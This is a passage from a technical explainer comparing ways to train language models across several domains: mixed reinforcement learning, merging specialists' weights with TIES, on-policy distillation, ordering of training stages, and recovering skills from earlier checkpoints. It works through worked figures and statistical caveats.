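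Three agents each worked with three base models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, for 45 combinations of agent, model and category. In 24 of them, the final model scored below the model from the round with the highest average on the agent's tests. The final round was itself the best round for two of the nine pairs of agent and model, so only 35 combinations could show a difference. If the later rounds had no effect, about half of those 35 would still have fallen by chance. The 24 declines are therefore only moderate evidence that later rounds did harm, especially since categories within a run are not independent.

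One run shows why a team can't ship the best result in every category. The agent was Claude Code with the Opus 5 model, and the base model was Ministral-3-3B. The table gives changes from the base model on the held-out tests:

| Round | Maths | Science | Medicine | Finance | Code | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +3.7 | −0.4 | −1.9 | +3.2 | +10.0 | +2.9 |
| 2 | +3.8 | +2.5 | −7.8 | −0.4 | +11.8 | +2.0 |
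| 3 | +1.8 | +1.0 | +17.4 | +2.4 | +14.4 | +7.4 |
| 4 | −1.5 | +0.1 | +16.7 | +2.0 | +12.1 | +5.9 |
| 5 | −1.8 | −0.5 | +11.3 | +3.0 | +11.3 | +4.7 |

Taking the best score in each category gives an average gain of 8.3 points, but no single model achieved this, because those scores come from rounds 1, 2 and 3. Round 3 has the best average of the five. Its training started from the round 1 checkpoint, so it did not inherit the round 2 weights, which scored highest in maths and science. A company could run all three models and send each question to one of them, but that takes more memory, and it is not obvious which model should answer a medical question that needs arithmetic.

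In 43 of the 45 combinations, the selected round was not the best one for the category. The shortfall averaged 2.0 points and reached 6.9. Much of this could be noise. If all five rounds were equally good, the selected one would still miss the top score four times in five. If chance moved scores with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, the highest of five would exceed the average by 2.0, and Wang and colleagues report standard deviations between training seeds of mostly 1 to 3 points.

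The results also depend on how the categories are averaged. With the agent CheetahClaw, the selected models scored 0.3 points below the base models on average, but their average relative change was a 2.9% gain. Relative change gives more weight to categories with low starting scores.

### Merging weights and distilling several teachers

Some laboratories try to combine several models' best skills in one model. They train a specialist for each category from a shared starting model, then either merge the specialists' weights or train one model to imitate them all.

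If $\theta_0$ is the starting model and $\tau_i$ is the change that specialist $i$ made to it, the average of $N$ specialists is

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tau_i$$

Averaging five specialists shrinks a change that only one made to a fifth of its size. TIES, a widely used merging method, tries to avoid this. It first drops each specialist's smallest changes. Then, for each weight, it checks whether the positive or the negative changes have the larger total, and averages only the changes with that sign. Suppose five specialists changed a weight by +0.4, +0.2, −0.1, 0 and 0. The plain average is +0.1. If the three nonzero changes survive the first step, TIES drops the negative one and gives +0.3.

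Distillation works on answers instead of weights. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes an answer, and the specialist for that category indicates how likely it would have been to choose each token. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, a report on an Nvidia model, calculate the advantage of token $y_t$ as

$$a_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid s_t)$$

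where $s_t$ is the prompt and the answer so far. If the student gave the token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher 0.6, the advantage is +1.10. If the teacher's probability is 0.05, the advantage is −1.39. Every token gets its own signal, whereas GRPO gives all tokens in an answer the same one. A prompt that GRPO could not use, because all the rollouts fail, can still teach the student something. But the student also learns the teacher's mistakes.

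### Mixed training compared with combined specialists

*To Mix or To Merge* compared these methods with training on all categories together. The team first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million examples. It then used GRPO to train that model into five specialists, for 400 steps each, and one mixed model, for 1,000 steps on the combined data. The table shows the average benchmark score in each category. The specialist column gives each specialist's score in its own category.

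| Category | Before reinforcement learning | Specialist | Mixed training | Distillation | TIES merging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths | 53.7 | 74.0 | 77.3 | 77.5 | 77.9 |
| Code | 54.0 | 61.9 | 59.9 | 61.1 | 59.3 |
| Science | 24.2 | 30.0 | 30.4 | 31.2 | 32.8 |
| Instruction following | 59.0 | 75.2 | 77.4 | 76.5 | 73.7 |
| Tool use | 50.1 | 59.1 | 60.7 | 61.4 | 61.7 |
| All nine benchmarks | 48.0 | 60.2 | 61.2 | 61.6 | 61.0 |

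The three combined models are effectively tied. Each method had one run, and the team sampled five of the nine benchmarks only once per question, so differences of half a point mean little. Plain averaging of the weights did clearly worse, at 53.7.

All three combined models scored higher than the specialists on average, though none matched the code specialist in code. In some pairs, merging improved results in one specialist's field but not the other's. Adding the code specialist to the maths specialist raised AIME 2024 from 77.7 to 80.3, but adding the maths specialist to the code specialist lowered a coding benchmark from 65.0 to 60.4.

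Mixed training took 10,051 GPU hours, compared with 15,779 for the five specialists and another 1,452 for distillation. It therefore used 58% of the GPU hours needed for the distilled model, or 64% of those needed for a merged model if merging itself takes none.

The team also merged specialists trained for only 200 steps each, so that both routes used 1,000 steps in total. The merged model averaged 57.0, compared with 61.2 for mixed training. The mixed model probably still used more compute despite the equal step counts, because the shorter specialist runs would have taken about 7,900 GPU hours at the full runs' average GPU hours per step.

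Mixed training lowered scores on a skill that none of the nine benchmarks measured. The team showed each model its own reasoning without the final answer and asked whether the reasoning was sufficient to support a correct answer. The fine-tuned starting model scored 83.3 on average, the merged model 82.3 and the distilled model 81.0, but the mixed model scored only 58.1. Some of this drop may be due to formatting, since the scoring program treated a missing verdict as "insufficient". A developer who plans to use the mixed model to check reasoning would still want to investigate the drop before choosing it.

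### How laboratories order the stages

According to *To Mix or To Merge*, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 used mixed reinforcement learning, while GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash trained specialists and then combined them. Yang and colleagues used elements of both for their 30-billion-parameter model. After supervised fine-tuning, it went through these stages:

1. Instruction following, for about 180 steps.
2. A mixture of science questions, tool use and structured output, for about 70 steps.
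3. Distillation from three earlier checkpoints, for 40 to 50 steps.
4. Human preferences, for about 30 steps.
5. Long documents, for about 30 steps.
6. Competitive programming.
7. Software engineering.

Instruction-following training comes first because the team found that it can damage performance on human preferences, while later preference training hardly affects instruction following. The second stage combines categories whose responses take similar amounts of time to generate and grade, and the team saw no regressions from mixing them. Long-document training has its own stage because adding other categories to it lowered scores on unrelated benchmarks.

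These reasons are plausible, but the paper does not report a controlled test in which the same model is trained in two different orders. The two smaller studies of order described earlier contradict each other, so another team has little basis for copying this sequence without testing it. Yang and colleagues used a different order for their previous model and argue that the best order depends on the model's current behaviour.

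The third stage uses three teachers to restore skills that the earlier stages damaged. The maths teacher is the checkpoint from before any reinforcement learning, since later training can shorten the model's reasoning and hurt its maths. Another teacher comes from preference training on that same checkpoint, and the last comes from the first two stages. The best checkpoint for one category can therefore be useful even if it is too weak in other categories to release.

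The claim that distillation learns in fewer steps does have controlled comparisons behind it. Starting from the same checkpoint and training only on maths, GRPO raised AIME 2025 from 89.9 to 91.0 in 25 steps, and distillation reached 92.0 within 30. The gap on a test of human preferences was larger:

| Training | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
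| Human preferences | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

The step counts leave out the teacher's own training, and the teacher had already gone through preference training. Distillation is therefore a fast way to transfer a skill that some checkpoint already has, but the comparison does not show that creating a skill this way takes less training.

Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 560 billion parameters. The team first trained specialists, then merged both their models and their data. Tool-use training covered more than 10,000 environments in over 20 domains. Software created many of these environments by writing tools and databases for a domain, testing the code, and building tasks from chains of interdependent tools. The team gradually added faults to the environments because real tools also fail.

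The report compares two versions of an earlier training stage, and the version with synthetic tool-use examples had a higher pass@k on a tool-use benchmark. The finished model's scores are weaker evidence for training specialists first, because they also reflect its size, data and environments. *To Mix or To Merge* tests that choice more directly, but only on a 4-billion-parameter model.

### Recovering skills from earlier checkpoints

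Before repairing a lost skill, a developer should remove whatever damaged it, or further training may damage it again. OpenAI did this when it withdrew the reward that favoured goblins. Once the cause is gone, old checkpoints can be useful as teachers. *Agentic-OPD* (Bian, Gong and colleagues, 2026) recovers skills after a run ends, whereas ReMind reviews solved prompts during the run.

To measure what a training run had lost, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool and tested 100 checkpoints over 500 steps. The final checkpoint solved 2,808 validation questions, but 4,553 questions, or 62% more, were each solved by at least three checkpoints.

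Like the forgetting scores described earlier, this gap could be largely due to chance. A question with a constant 5% success rate would be answered correctly at three or more of 100 independent checkpoints 88% of the time. If success rates on the 4,553 questions had stayed constant at an average of 62%, the final checkpoint would have solved about 2,800 of them, even though the model had forgotten nothing.

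The recovery method starts with the checkpoint that did best on validation questions and keeps all the saved checkpoints as possible teachers:

1. It finds the teacher that solves the most validation questions the student gets wrong, with extra weight on questions that recent teachers have not covered.
2. The student and the teacher both attempt a batch of training questions, several times each.
3. The method keeps only questions on which the teacher succeeds more often, and only the student's failed attempts at them.
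4. The student learns from the teacher's token probabilities on those attempts, ignoring text that came from the search tool.
5. After a set number of steps, the method tests the student again and chooses the next teacher.

The most useful teacher is often not the most accurate one. In a run with Qwen3-4B, the step-490 checkpoint was the most accurate teacher, at 54.9%, and solved 57 of the questions the student still got wrong. The step-250 checkpoint was 52.8% accurate but solved 78 of them.

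Average accuracy on seven search benchmarks rose from 35.6% to 38.4% for Qwen2.5-3B, from 38.8% to 46.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 47.8% to 50.4% for Qwen3-4B. Qwen2.5-3B also improved in four other domains. Its average rose from 26.1% to 32.1% on maths with a code interpreter and from 88.5% to 91.0% on simulated household tasks, although its success at heating objects in those tasks fell from 96% to 92%.

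Comparisons on the two benchmarks used for training show where the gains came from:

| Method, with Qwen2.5-3B | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 42.1 | 34.8 |
| Best merge of checkpoints without more training | 43.7 | 36.2 |
| Merging alternated with more reinforcement learning | 45.0 | 37.4 |
| Agentic-OPD | 45.4 | 37.9 |
| Agentic-OPD with random teachers | 43.6 | 36.1 |
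| Agentic-OPD without the filters in steps 3 and 4 | 42.7 | 35.3 |

Both the choice of teacher and the filters seem to matter. But the lead over merging with more reinforcement learning is only about half a point, and the comparison doesn't include a run that only continues GRPO with the same amount of computation. The filters add a lot of computation because they discard most of the generated answers. If a tenth of the student's attempts pass, filling a batch takes 20 times as many rollouts as it would without filtering, half of them from the teacher.

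The evidence that the method recovers particular skills is weaker than the evidence that it raises benchmark scores. In the Qwen3-4B run, Bian and colleagues followed 2,000 validation questions, and the student gained 60 that it had previously failed and lost 45 that it had previously solved. McNemar's test gives a $z$ of 1.5, so the difference could be chance. The team also used these questions to choose the teachers and the student's best checkpoint, which biases the comparison towards gains. At least one earlier checkpoint had solved each recovered question, but with 100 checkpoints to search, that would probably be true of most questions the student can solve.
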